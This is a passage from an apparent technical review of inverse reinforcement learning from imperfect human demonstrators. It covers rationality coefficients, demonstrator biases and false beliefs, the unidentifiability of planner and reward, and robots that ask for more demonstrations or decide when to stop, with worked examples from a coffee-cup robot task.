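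A rough calculation shows why the moderate driver treats the patches differently. Suppose the car has a 0.2 probability of slipping into a cone. Ignoring the ice lowers the expected reward by about 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the car would hit a parked car instead, the driver would lose 100 for the collision and miss the 100 for arriving, so ignoring the ice lowers the expected reward by about 0.2 × 200 = 40. With a bias of 10 and a mental cost of 1, noticing the ice is worthwhile only beside the parked car, and with a bias of 100 it is never worthwhile.

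A learner that assumes the driver saw every patch of ice has to explain the crossings through the reward. A low penalty for hitting parked cars would not explain why the same driver steers carefully around them on a dry road. If the driver enjoyed ice, they should seek it out. Adding random noise doesn't help much either, because a driver who has overlooked a patch drives straight over it without hesitating. Banerjee and colleagues report evidence that standard IRL is not guaranteed to recover the behaviour of such drivers.

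They also tried to estimate the biases from the routes of 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 trips per driver. The estimates were more accurate for cones than for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car has such serious consequences that drivers usually notice it whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their routes. The biases that could do the most harm are therefore among the hardest to detect from ordinary driving.

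### Why the optimistic and pessimistic results differ

Hong and colleagues prove that the reward error shrinks as the demonstrator model becomes more accurate, while Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake in the model can leave a large reward error. Both proofs cover mistakes about the discount factor and the transition probabilities, but they reach seemingly contradictory results because they rest on different assumptions.

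| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that fit the data | Exactly one | Often many |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in the ordering of policies |
| What the guarantee must cover | The average data set, at the true reward | Every reward that the designer allows |
| Condition on the model | Log-probabilities curve by at least c | The same behaviour for rewards that differ only by shaping or by shifting reward between outcomes |

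The most important difference is in the first row. If the learner can choose a separate reward for every transition, potential shaping changes the reward without changing the predicted behaviour. The log-probability is then flat in some directions, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound allows an unlimited error in the cases where Skalse and Abate find large errors. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the designer had fixed everything except one number, which left no room for shaping.

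A designer can therefore move from the pessimistic case towards the optimistic one by fixing more of the reward in advance and by collecting demonstrations in which the remaining unknowns affect the person's choices. Both theorems assume that the true reward is among the candidates, so neither covers a designer who fixes part of the reward incorrectly. For example, if the person cares about the cup's height but the designer's reward has no term for height, the true reward is not among the candidates.

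Hong and colleagues' bound is also compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a wrong model can be worse than no inference at all, because the bound limits the error only in proportion to the divergence, which can be large. In the example with two prizes, the Boltzmann model gives the myopic person's choice a probability of 0.047, so the divergence is ln(1/0.047), or about 3.1, compared with 0.054 for the person with the unsteady hand. Apart from the ten Lunar Lander players, every demonstrator in these experiments was simulated, so the experiments don't show which of the two cases is closer to how people usually behave.

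## Models that allow for a demonstrator's errors

A designer who knows that people depart from the Boltzmann model can try to build those departures into the learner. The smallest change is to keep the formula but measure β instead of guessing it. Larger changes are to let β vary, to change the assumptions about what the person believes or how far ahead they plan, or to abandon the formula. Each change drops one of the model's requirements, but the learner then needs extra information about the person, which demonstrations alone often can't provide.

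### Measuring β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that designers should measure β separately for each type of feedback. Steering a robot arm is harder than saying which of two recorded movements is better, so the same person may have a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons. Both use the same formula, but the choice set for a comparison has only two options.

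To measure β, the experimenter tells the person which reward to pursue and records their choices. The learner then picks the β that makes those choices most probable. Because the reward is known, β is no longer confounded with the reward's scale.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colours, each with its own reward. The learner used five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards to fit β, then five more to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the learner with the fitted β did about as well as one given the true value. When they were also noisier than β = 1 implies, it did much better than a learner with β fixed at 1.

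This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong β does not harm the ranking of policies, because the proof assumes unlimited data and a reward whose scale can adjust to compensate for the wrong β. In these simulations, the learner had five pieces of feedback, and every candidate reward had the same overall size.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and the cup task shows why. Suppose the robot believes that the penalty w for passing over the laptop is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The true penalty is 4, and the person's β is 0.5, so they go around the laptop on 76 per cent of trips. The robot sees one trip around the laptop and one over it.

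| β the robot assumes | Probability it gives to w = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

With β = 5, the robot assumes that mistakes are very rare. Going around would be worse than going across by 1.71 if w were 0, and going across would be worse than going around by 2.29 if w were 4. The robot favors the explanation with the smaller mistake and becomes almost certain that w is 0, which is wrong. With β = 0.1, it just learns slowly. After two trips around, it would assign the true penalty a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.87 for a robot with the correct β.

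Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is safe with a perfect demonstrator, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof omits the sum in the formula's denominator, and the claim is false in general. If someone always goes around the laptop, the likelihood keeps rising with w, so any larger penalty that the designer allows has a higher likelihood than a true penalty of 4. The learner still identifies the best route but gets the strength of the preference wrong. Similarly, in their simulations, underestimating β hardly affected how well the robot performed under the true reward but increased the error in the inferred reward values.

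A test in Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supports the advice to err toward a low β when data are scarce. Their method approximates the posterior over rewards in tasks that are too large for earlier Bayesian methods. It does not estimate β, and in the main experiments the learner used the value that had generated the demonstrations. In a separate test on grids, they simulated experts with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and trained learners that assumed each of these values on each expert's demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the learner did better when it assumed a lower β than the expert's. The effect depended on the amount of data, and the researchers measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, not how accurate its reward was.

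### When a better β helps with biased people

A fitted β can partly make up for errors that are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moments of a trip. On a scale where 0 is the best possible performance and 1 is that of a random policy, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. The last two figures are too close to distinguish, given standard errors of about 0.1.

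Fitting β didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for them varied with the reward, so a value fitted on known rewards was a poor estimate for an unknown reward. When their optimism was extreme, no combination of reward and β could reproduce their behaviour.

Extreme short-sightedness caused a different failure. The Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour closely, with a fitted β that hardly varied between rewards, but the learner still did worse than one with an exact model of the bias. Nearly every candidate reward fitted the behaviour equally well, so the good fit did not help identify the right one.

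Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people on the same kind of grid. They deliberately made demonstrations awkward to give by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. Each person worked with five known rewards, and the learner fitted β on four of them and used it to infer the fifth. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the evidence is weaker than the first p-value suggests.

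The method also requires people to adopt a reward that someone else has given them. They can do this easily with coloured tiles, but it is less clear how to get them to set aside a real preference for an hour, such as not wanting coffee on their keyboard.

### Different people, different errors

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, drop the requirement that one reward and one β describe everyone. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator i a separate rationality coefficient β_i and adds a personal bias ε_i to the shared reward weights θ. The person chooses actions with probability

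P(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i × Q_soft(s, a)),

where Q_soft comes from the weights θ + ε_i. A person with a shaky hand has a low β_i and a bias near zero. Someone who steadily steers the cup too close to the laptop because of a misleading camera angle has a high β_i and a large bias.

The learner adjusts all these numbers together, using the gap between each person's demonstrated feature counts and the counts that the model expects from them:

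- slope for ε_i = β_i × (demonstrated − expected)
- slope for θ = the sum of these slopes over all the demonstrators.

More precise demonstrators therefore influence the shared reward more. The data must identify who gave each demonstration, but nobody has to rate the demonstrators beforehand.

However, the data can't determine all of the model's parameters, because a person's behaviour depends only on β_i × (θ + ε_i). Suppose three people, each with a β of 1, act as though the penalty for passing over the laptop were 1, 2 and 3. A true penalty of 2 with biases of −1, 0 and 1 explains this perfectly, and so does a true penalty of 4 with biases of −3, −2 and −1. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights maximise the likelihood and acknowledge that other weights do too. If nothing restricts the biases, every possible θ reaches the same maximum, because the biases can change to keep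 each person's θ + ε_i the same.

The outcome then depends on how the learner searches. The slope for θ is the sum of the slopes for the biases, so if θ and the biases all start at zero and the learner updates them with the same step size, θ always equals the sum of the biases. With β fixed at 1, the three people in the example give a shared penalty of 1.5 and biases of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With more people, the shared penalty gets closer to the average of the individual ones. This simple version therefore amounts to assuming that people's biases cancel out. An error they all share, such as one from steering by the same misleading camera, becomes part of the inferred reward.

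### Errors that depend on the situation

A person may also be careful in one place and careless in another. Lerner replaces the constant β with a function of the state, so that

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) × r(s)),

where the sum runs over the states in trajectory ξ, and both β(s) and the reward r(s) are weighted sums of the state's features. This drops the requirement that β stay the same throughout a task. A related idea gives each feature, rather than each state, its own β.

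β is now confounded with the scale of the reward in every state. Halving the reward for a square and doubling β there leaves the predictions unchanged. Because the formula multiplies the two functions, so does swapping the weights for the reward with the weights for β. With one demonstrator, the learner cannot tell which weights describe what the person wants and which describe how careful they are.

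Lerner's solution is to learn from several people who share a reward but differ in where they are careful, so that what they have in common must be the reward. This relies on the simple form of β(s). If each square had its own unrestricted β, the learner could halve the reward for a square, double everyone's β there, and fit the demonstrations equally well, however many people took part.

The evidence for the method is a single grid example in which the learner recovered the weights that had generated the simulated behaviour. Lerner designed other experiments, some using recordings of real Overcooked players, but did not run them.

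### False beliefs about what actions do

The robot with the swapped joystick learned the reverse of what its teacher wanted because it assumed that the teacher knew which way the arm would go. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop that assumption. Their demonstrator follows maximum causal entropy with β = 1, but plans with

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)],

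where T holds the transition probabilities that the person believes in, which may differ from the real ones. Someone who pushes the joystick the wrong way is then making a sensible choice for the arm they think they are controlling.

The learner first watches the person do tasks with known rewards, and looks for the beliefs that make their actions most probable. The recordings don't show what the person expected, so the learner fits one set of action values for each task and one set of beliefs for all the tasks, with a penalty whenever the values and beliefs violate the equation above. It then uses the estimated beliefs in place of the real transition probabilities to infer an unknown reward.

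Watching a person do one known task is not enough to identify what they believe their actions do. If they are trying to reach the left edge of a grid, a belief that every move leads straight there explains everything they do. A second task with a different target makes this explanation harder to maintain, because the same beliefs must account for both sets of moves. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, as if the person had merely confused one action with another. This limit suits a joystick with swapped controls, but it would exclude someone who imagines that a robot arm can pass through a laptop.

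In a simulated grid world, standard maximum causal entropy IRL could not learn the reward of a person with false beliefs, but it learned the reward accurately once it was given estimates of those beliefs. Twelve people also played Lunar Lander. Their estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did, and the software could use those beliefs to infer where a player was trying to go and steer there. This is evidence that real players have false beliefs that a model can capture. However, only the simulation tested whether the method recovers an unknown reward, because the study with real players tested assistance.

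The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, which is less plausible for a beginner who sees the lander drift the wrong way and adjusts. It also depends on having tasks with known rewards, since Reddy and colleagues report that learning the beliefs is usually too difficult when the rewards are also unknown.

### Ignorance and inconsistent discounting

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled two further sources of error in 2016, ignorance and inconsistent discounting. The second can make a person depart from their own plan without any noise. Suppose someone is walking home to a dinner worth 8. One step before home there is a kiosk that sells crisps worth 5, and eating them would spoil the dinner. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward that is t steps away counts as

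reward / (1 + k × t).

With k = 1, the crisps are worth 5/4 = 1.25 to the person three steps from the kiosk, and the dinner is worth 8/5 = 1.6, so the person plans to walk past. At the kiosk, the crisps are worth 5 and the dinner is worth 4, so the person buys the crisps.

A learner that assumes the person is optimal and has a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that the crisps are worth at least 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, while one that correctly models how the person discounts will infer only that they are worth at least 4. These estimates would lead the two learners to different decisions about whether to help this person by choosing a street without a kiosk.

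The purchase is consistent with steep discounting, a love of crisps, or a false belief that there is no dinner at home, so it doesn't show which learner is right. If the person had earlier turned down an offer of crisps at the kiosk, the change of mind would be evidence of inconsistent discounting. With a constant discount factor, moving both rewards three steps further away shrinks them in the same proportion, so the person's preference would not reverse. A learner can use this evidence only if its designer has included inconsistent discounting among the possible explanations.

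### Foresight that changes with the situation

People may plan further ahead on an empty road than in heavy traffic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, represent this with a mixture of planners that share a reward:

P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × π_h(a | s).

Planner π_h adds up the reward over the first h steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. The weights p(h | s) determine how much each planner contributes in state s. The method drops the usual assumption that a person looks equally far ahead in every situation.

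It builds on *adversarial IRL*, which trains a policy to imitate people and a second component to distinguish the imitation from real behaviour. The reward comes from the second component. The researchers tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, using episodes left out of training. The table gives the share of moves in which the person took the model's most probable action.

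| Task | Standard adversarial IRL | With state-dependent foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking on a highway | 62.9% | 71.8% |

These gains in predicting behaviour are substantial, but they don't show that the inferred reward improved. The learner gives all the planners equal weight while it learns the reward. It fits the state-dependent weights only afterwards, with the reward and planners frozen, so those weights cannot affect the reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also report that the shared reward was consistent with the one from the standard method.

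A small value of h, the inferred foresight, does not mean that the person ignores the future, because every planner includes an estimate of what happens after its h steps. The measures of foresight correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsive movement, which suggests that the measures capture real differences between people.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

The models so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but it will change during the recordings if the person is new to the task or unsure of their own tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They ask what an observer could infer from seeing which films the person chose but not how much the person enjoyed them.

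One model from Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes only that the person has *no regret*, meaning that the average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by simply guessing that the person's latest choice is the best one. For a single repeated decision, the total loss from following these guesses exceeds the person's own total loss by at most 1. But the observer cannot generally learn how good the options are. A person who ends up watching only thrillers has no regret whether comedies are slightly worse or much worse, so no method can guarantee a shrinking average error in the estimated reward values, as the researchers prove.

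Their other model is a Boltzmann chooser with changing estimates:

P_t(a) ∝ exp(β × R_t(a)),

where R_t is what the person thinks the rewards are at time t. The total error in these estimates must grow more slowly than the number of choices. The observer picks the reward whose Boltzmann probabilities match how often the person has chosen each option so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this method, provided that the observer knows what the rewards of all the options add up to.

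For example, suppose β is 1 and route A is worth 1 more than route B. For the first ten trips the person thinks the routes are equal, and after that they know the true values. Over 100 trips they will take A about 71 per cent of the time, so the observer infers a difference of 0.89. Over 1,000 trips the estimate rises to 0.99.

More data helps here because the mistakes are temporary. If the person settles on B after one unlucky trip and never tries A again, their estimates do not converge and the guarantee does not apply. The person must also keep choosing noisily after learning the true values, because an observer needs the remaining noise to infer how much those values differ.

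### Limits on the loss instead of probabilities

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make no assumption about how likely each mistake is. For each demonstrator k, the designer states a limit ε_k on how far the person's average return falls below the best possible. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

best return under r − return of demonstrator k under r ≤ ε_k.

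The learner keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator's total loss stays within a limit. This drops the Boltzmann model's assumptions about the pattern of errors, so a person may repeat the same mistake every day if the total loss stays within the limit.

In the cup task, going around the laptop is better than going across by w − 1.71. Suppose one person goes around on 80 per cent of trips and loses at most 0.5 on average. If w is above 1.71, the average loss is 0.2 × (w − 1.71), so w can be at most 4.21. If w is below 1.71, the average loss is 0.8 × (1.71 − w), so w must be at least about 1.1. A second person always goes around and loses at most 0.1, so w must be at least 1.61. Together, these bounds put w between 1.61 and 4.21.

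The upper limit on the penalty comes entirely from the less careful person, whose occasional trips across the laptop would lose more than the designer allows if the penalty were enormous. A perfect demonstrator would set no upper limit.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator visits enough new state-action pairs and has a low enough limit. In their formulation, rewards are never negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. If earlier demonstrations cover 20 pairs and the new demonstrator spends a tenth of the time outside them, a limit below 0.1/20 = 0.005 is low enough.

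They also give two conditions under which the remaining rewards make the best policy optimal or nearly so. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal person. The other is that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with someone's limit, and that limit is close to the person's actual loss. This second condition doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator. They then construct cases in which the first condition holds almost perfectly, but maximum-entropy IRL with a separate β for each person still infers a wrong reward. These cases show that the older method can fail, but they don't show that it usually does.

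All the guarantees assume that the limits are correct. If the designer had wrongly declared that the first person loses at most 0.2, the range for w would have been 1.61 to 2.71. A true penalty of 4 would be outside that range, and the designer couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because some penalties would still satisfy both limits. A designer also probably couldn't know the loss without already knowing much of the reward. Ratings such as "better" and "worse" don't measure how much return an operator loses.

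Correct limits can still allow useless reward functions, such as one that gives every state-action pair the same reward, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing among the functions that remain.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

All these methods restrict how the person might turn wants into behaviour. A more general method would learn both the reward and the *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, from the demonstrations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that this cannot work without further assumptions, because any behaviour fits many pairs of planner and reward.

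Suppose a person goes around the laptop on every trip. Three pairs explain this equally well:

| Planner | Reward for going around | Reward for going across |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 | 0 |
| Always goes around, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

According to the first line, the robot should keep coffee away from the laptop. According to the second, it should carry coffee over the laptop, since the person has been failing to do so. According to the third, it doesn't matter where the robot carries the coffee. The same construction works for any behaviour. One can reward whatever the person does, penalise it and assume that the person seeks penalties, or treat it all as habit. Even a complete record of what the person would do in every situation would not show which explanation is right. This ambiguity is worse than the one from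 potential shaping, where the same behaviour was best under all the rewards in the original setting.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not select the right pair of planner and reward. One measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. A planner and a reward together produce the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only that program and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 for whatever this program does", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. The right pair must also specify which actions were mistakes, which will probably make its program longer.

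Even if the shortest program for human behaviour uses a set of wants, so that the true explanation is also short, simplicity gives almost no reason to reject a program that reverses the sign of the reward and then seeks the lowest total. That program is only a few characters longer and produces the same behaviour.

Current methods avoid the problem by excluding most planners from the start. Requiring β to be positive rules out a person who always takes the worst action. The standard Boltzmann model also excludes fixed habits, since it predicts random choices when all rewards are equal. Models that allow for habits, such as a distribution over whole policies, must exclude the third line another way.

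### What could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about how a person's behaviour relates to their interests, which it cannot get from observing behaviour. A weak one might be that people do better than chance by their own standards. This rules out the second and third lines of the table. It also implies that w is above 1.71 for the person who goes around the laptop on 80 per cent of trips, because otherwise this person would do no better than someone who tosses a coin.

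So a weak assumption can determine the direction of a preference, but it barely limits how strong that preference is. Penalties of 3.10, 4 and 400 all satisfy it. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 selects 3.10, and a limit of 0.5 on the average loss excludes 400. Both of these assumptions are much stronger claims about the person, and a designer could easily get either wrong.

An experimenter can test the planner directly by using tasks with known rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explored this in a 2019 study of whether a learner could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. In the example, an experimenter could remove the laptop and pay the person for going across. A person who takes the best action will go across, while the other two will go around. If the experimenter pays for going around instead, only the person who takes the worst action will go across. Two tasks are therefore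 enough to tell these three planners apart. Reddy and colleagues similarly needed more than one task to identify a person's beliefs.

The result is useful only if the person adopts the experimenter's reward and plans the same way when pursuing their own, and neither is certain. Visitors to the RoboCrowd café seemed to want more than the sweets. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β for optimistic people changed with the reward even in simulation. A person might also plan more carefully for money than at home, or less carefully. Behaviour on the known tasks cannot rule this out, so the learner still relies on an assumption. Researchers can partly check it by holding back some of the known tasks and predicting the person's behaviour on them from the others.

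Evidence from outside the demonstrations can also help. The correlations that Kim, Jeong and colleagues found with questionnaires provide one such check on the planner. People can also say what they want. If a person says "I'd walk four extra squares to keep coffee off that keyboard", the robot has evidence about the size of w that does not depend on how often their hand slips. Using this evidence requires assuming that people usually try to tell the truth about coffee and laptops, because speech is also behaviour, and someone who always took the worst action might say the opposite of what they meant. But that assumption is far less risky than assuming a particular formula for their mistakes.

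## Asking for the demonstrations that are missing

A better demonstrator model cannot recover a preference that had no effect on the demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. They care about the laptop too, but can't control everything at once. A learner that treats variation as indifference will give the laptop almost no weight.

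Merker and colleagues represent uneven attention by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i × θ_i × f_i(ξ)).

Here f_i(ξ) is the total of feature i along trajectory ξ, θ_i is the feature's weight in the reward, and β_i is how reliably the person acts on the feature. If β_i is zero, that feature's term disappears, so every value of θ_i fits the recordings equally well.

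Even when β_i is above zero, the recordings determine only the product of β_i and the weight θ_i, as with a single β. A product of 0.1 could come from a θ_i of 0.1 and a β_i of 1, or from a θ_i of 2 and a β_i of 0.05.

The robot can tell these two cases apart by asking the person to concentrate on the laptop. If the product then rises to 2, the person cared about the laptop all along but hadn't been attending to it. If it stays at 0.1, they probably don't care much. This assumes that the request affects the person's behaviour only through their attention. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop might still keep well away from it once the robot has mentioned it, because they think it must matter.

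### Finding the neglected feature

Merker and colleagues' method chooses what to ask about by finding features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. A variance is hard to interpret by itself because features have different units and some tasks force more variation than others. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators with every combination of attended and ignored features. For each feature, they got one distribution of variances for demonstrators who attend to it and another for those who ignore it.

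Suppose the cup's distance from the laptop typically has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres when people attend to it and 5 when they don't. If ten demonstrations have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the two explanations are about equally likely. If the standard deviation is 4, inattention is almost a thousand times as likely. (Both figures assume that the distances are normally distributed.)

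The method makes this comparison for every possible set of ignored features, multiplies the likelihoods of the individual variances, and picks the most probable set. Multiplying the likelihoods treats the variances as independent, but in practice features often vary together.

Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, and asking about them would waste the person's time. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2, filter out features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. Cutting eight features to four also reduces the number of possible sets from 256 to 16. But the robot will never ask about an unusual preference. If someone wants coffee kept away from the apple on the table, and most people wouldn't care, the filter removes the apple before the robot examines the demonstrations.

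The variance test can also miss a gap. If the laptop always sits in a far corner, every demonstration passes it at nearly the same distance. This low variance looks like careful attention to the laptop if the reference simulations used more varied tables. If the simulations used the same table, the two reference distributions are almost identical and the test reveals very little. A person who consistently misjudges the distance also passes the test, because their demonstrations hardly vary.

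### Combining the old and new demonstrations

Once the robot has identified a neglected feature, it says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It then fits one set of reward weights to the original and new demonstrations together by maximum-entropy IRL, but with different values of β_i for each group. For the original demonstrations, it gives the neglected feature a low β_i and the others a high one. For the new demonstrations, it does the reverse, on the assumption that a person who concentrates on the laptop attends less to everything else. The researchers chose the low and high values using simulated people.

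Suppose the person prefers a distance of 20 centimetres, and their return falls with the squared difference from that distance. Their ten original demonstrations average 20 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, and three new ones have the same average with a standard deviation of 2. If the learner pools all 13 with β = 1, it infers a weight of about 0.025. If it sets β to 0 for distance in the original ten and to 1 in the new three, it infers 0.125, about five times as large. If the new demonstrations had been as spread out as the old ones, the weight would have been 0.02, and the robot could more reasonably conclude that the person was indifferent.

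Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with four features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup was. Each simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five more on request. To score a learned reward, the researchers averaged the true reward of the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward. They expressed this average as a share of the range of true rewards across all test trajectories.

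Asking about the features that the variance test picked out gave higher scores than asking about random ones, and the scores were close to those the robot got when it knew which features the demonstrators had ignored. The advantage depended on which feature was ignored. When it was height, the learned reward scored well from the start, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low. These simulations favour the method, since the demonstrators behaved exactly as its model assumes and gave full attention to whatever the robot asked about.

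### The study with a real arm

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed the movement it had learned. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations per condition for each of two neglected features, and the learner combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations.

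| What the robot did before asking | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current movement | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but the improvement was only about 2 per cent of the full range. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

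However, the learner used separate values of β_i only when the robot had named the feature. Without them, the average change in that condition was −0.017, almost the same as in the others. When the researchers used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The study therefore shows that the question and the reweighting work in combination, but not that the question produces more useful demonstrations. Merker and colleagues defend combining them, arguing that the robot has no reason to assume that people focused on the laptop unless it asked them to. With 12 participants, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the question alone.

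Most people who were asked the question said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's movement often misidentified the problem. The demonstrations from people who were asked also varied more on the features that the robot had not named, as the reweighting assumes. But they interpreted the request in two ways. Some showed a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than in the other conditions, while others moved as far away as they could. The standard deviation between people's average distances rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137, on the study's own scale. A learner that pooled everyone's answers would treat this disagreement as a weaker preference.

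The robot also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it beforehand. The study therefore didn't examine whether the variance test can find what real people neglect. It also didn't examine how people respond to questions about a feature they don't care about, since everyone had instructions to care about all four. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations.

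### Deciding when to stop

A robot that can ask for demonstrations also needs to know when it has enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision on how badly the robot might perform. After each demonstration, the robot follows these steps:

1. It updates its posterior over rewards, using the action-value version of the Boltzmann model, and draws a sample of rewards from it.
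2. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each sampled reward, it calculates how much return this policy would lose compared with the best one, as a share of what a random policy would lose.
4. It finds the level that 95 per cent of these losses fall below, with an allowance for sampling error, and stops if that level is under a chosen threshold.

The level in the last step is the *value at risk*. The rule does not require the robot to know the reward exactly. If going around the laptop is better whether the penalty for passing over it is 4 or 400, the robot can stop without learning which penalty is right.

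In simulations with optimal demonstrators, the robot almost always judged correctly whether it had seen enough demonstrations. In a 5 × 5 grid, five or six demonstrations brought the estimated loss close to zero. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee requires about 180,000 demonstrations to limit the loss to 30 per cent of a random policy's. That guarantee relies on how often the demonstrator visits each state and needs no model of their mistakes, so the robot needs fewer demonstrations partly because it assumes the Boltzmann model is correct.

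As an example of what can go wrong in the cup task, suppose the penalty w is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and the person goes around the laptop on every trip the robot sees. Choosing the wrong route loses twice as much as choosing at random, so the robot stops once the probability that its route is wrong falls below 5 per cent.

| β the robot assumes | Trips around the laptop before it stops |
|---|---|
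| 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

If the person's real β is 0.5 and they don't mind the laptop at all, they will still go around it on 30 per cent of trips. A robot that assumes β = 5 will stop asking after one such trip, almost certain that the person does mind. A robot with the right β waits for four in a row, which this person would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. The posterior doesn't account for a wrong demonstrator model, because it measures uncertainty about the reward assuming that model is correct.

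Trinh and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they made some of the simulated demonstrations suboptimal. When up to about a fifth were suboptimal, the robot declared too early that it had seen enough demonstrations in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. This happened more often when the share was higher. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend, so it did not compensate by asking for more. The researchers suggest estimating a person's β before the teaching begins.

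They also had 11 people teach a simulated robot to cross a grid and to drive, and compared their stopping rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for three demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy agrees with every demonstration in a set kept aside for checking.

| Stopping rule | Grid states demonstrated | Grid rating (1–5) | Driving states demonstrated | Driving rating (1–5) |
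|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy unchanged | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Matches the checking set | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

People gave significantly fewer demonstrations under the value-at-risk rule, and their ratings of the learned policy did not differ significantly. On average, 14 per cent of the grid demonstrations and 8 per cent of the driving ones were suboptimal, so the rule tolerated some real mistakes. But these were simple tasks on a screen, and asking people how well a policy matches their intentions is a less direct check than measuring how much return the policy loses.

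### Choosing where to ask

The robot can also need fewer demonstrations if it chooses where they start. Trinh and colleagues had it request an action in the state where its value at risk was highest, which reduced the number of states it needed by about 13 per cent. The robot can instead choose the request with the highest *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the uncertainty in the posterior. A trip across a table without a laptop, for example, has an expected gain of zero because it would be equally likely under any penalty w. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this rule that targets the quality of the learned policy. The paper bounds the expected number of demonstrations needed to make the policy close to optimal with high probability, and claims the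 first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators.

Some gaps remain no matter where the demonstrations start. If the papers always lie beside the laptop, as in the earlier example, the demonstrations reveal only the sum of the two penalties. To separate them, someone has to rearrange the table so that a route can cross the laptop but not the papers.

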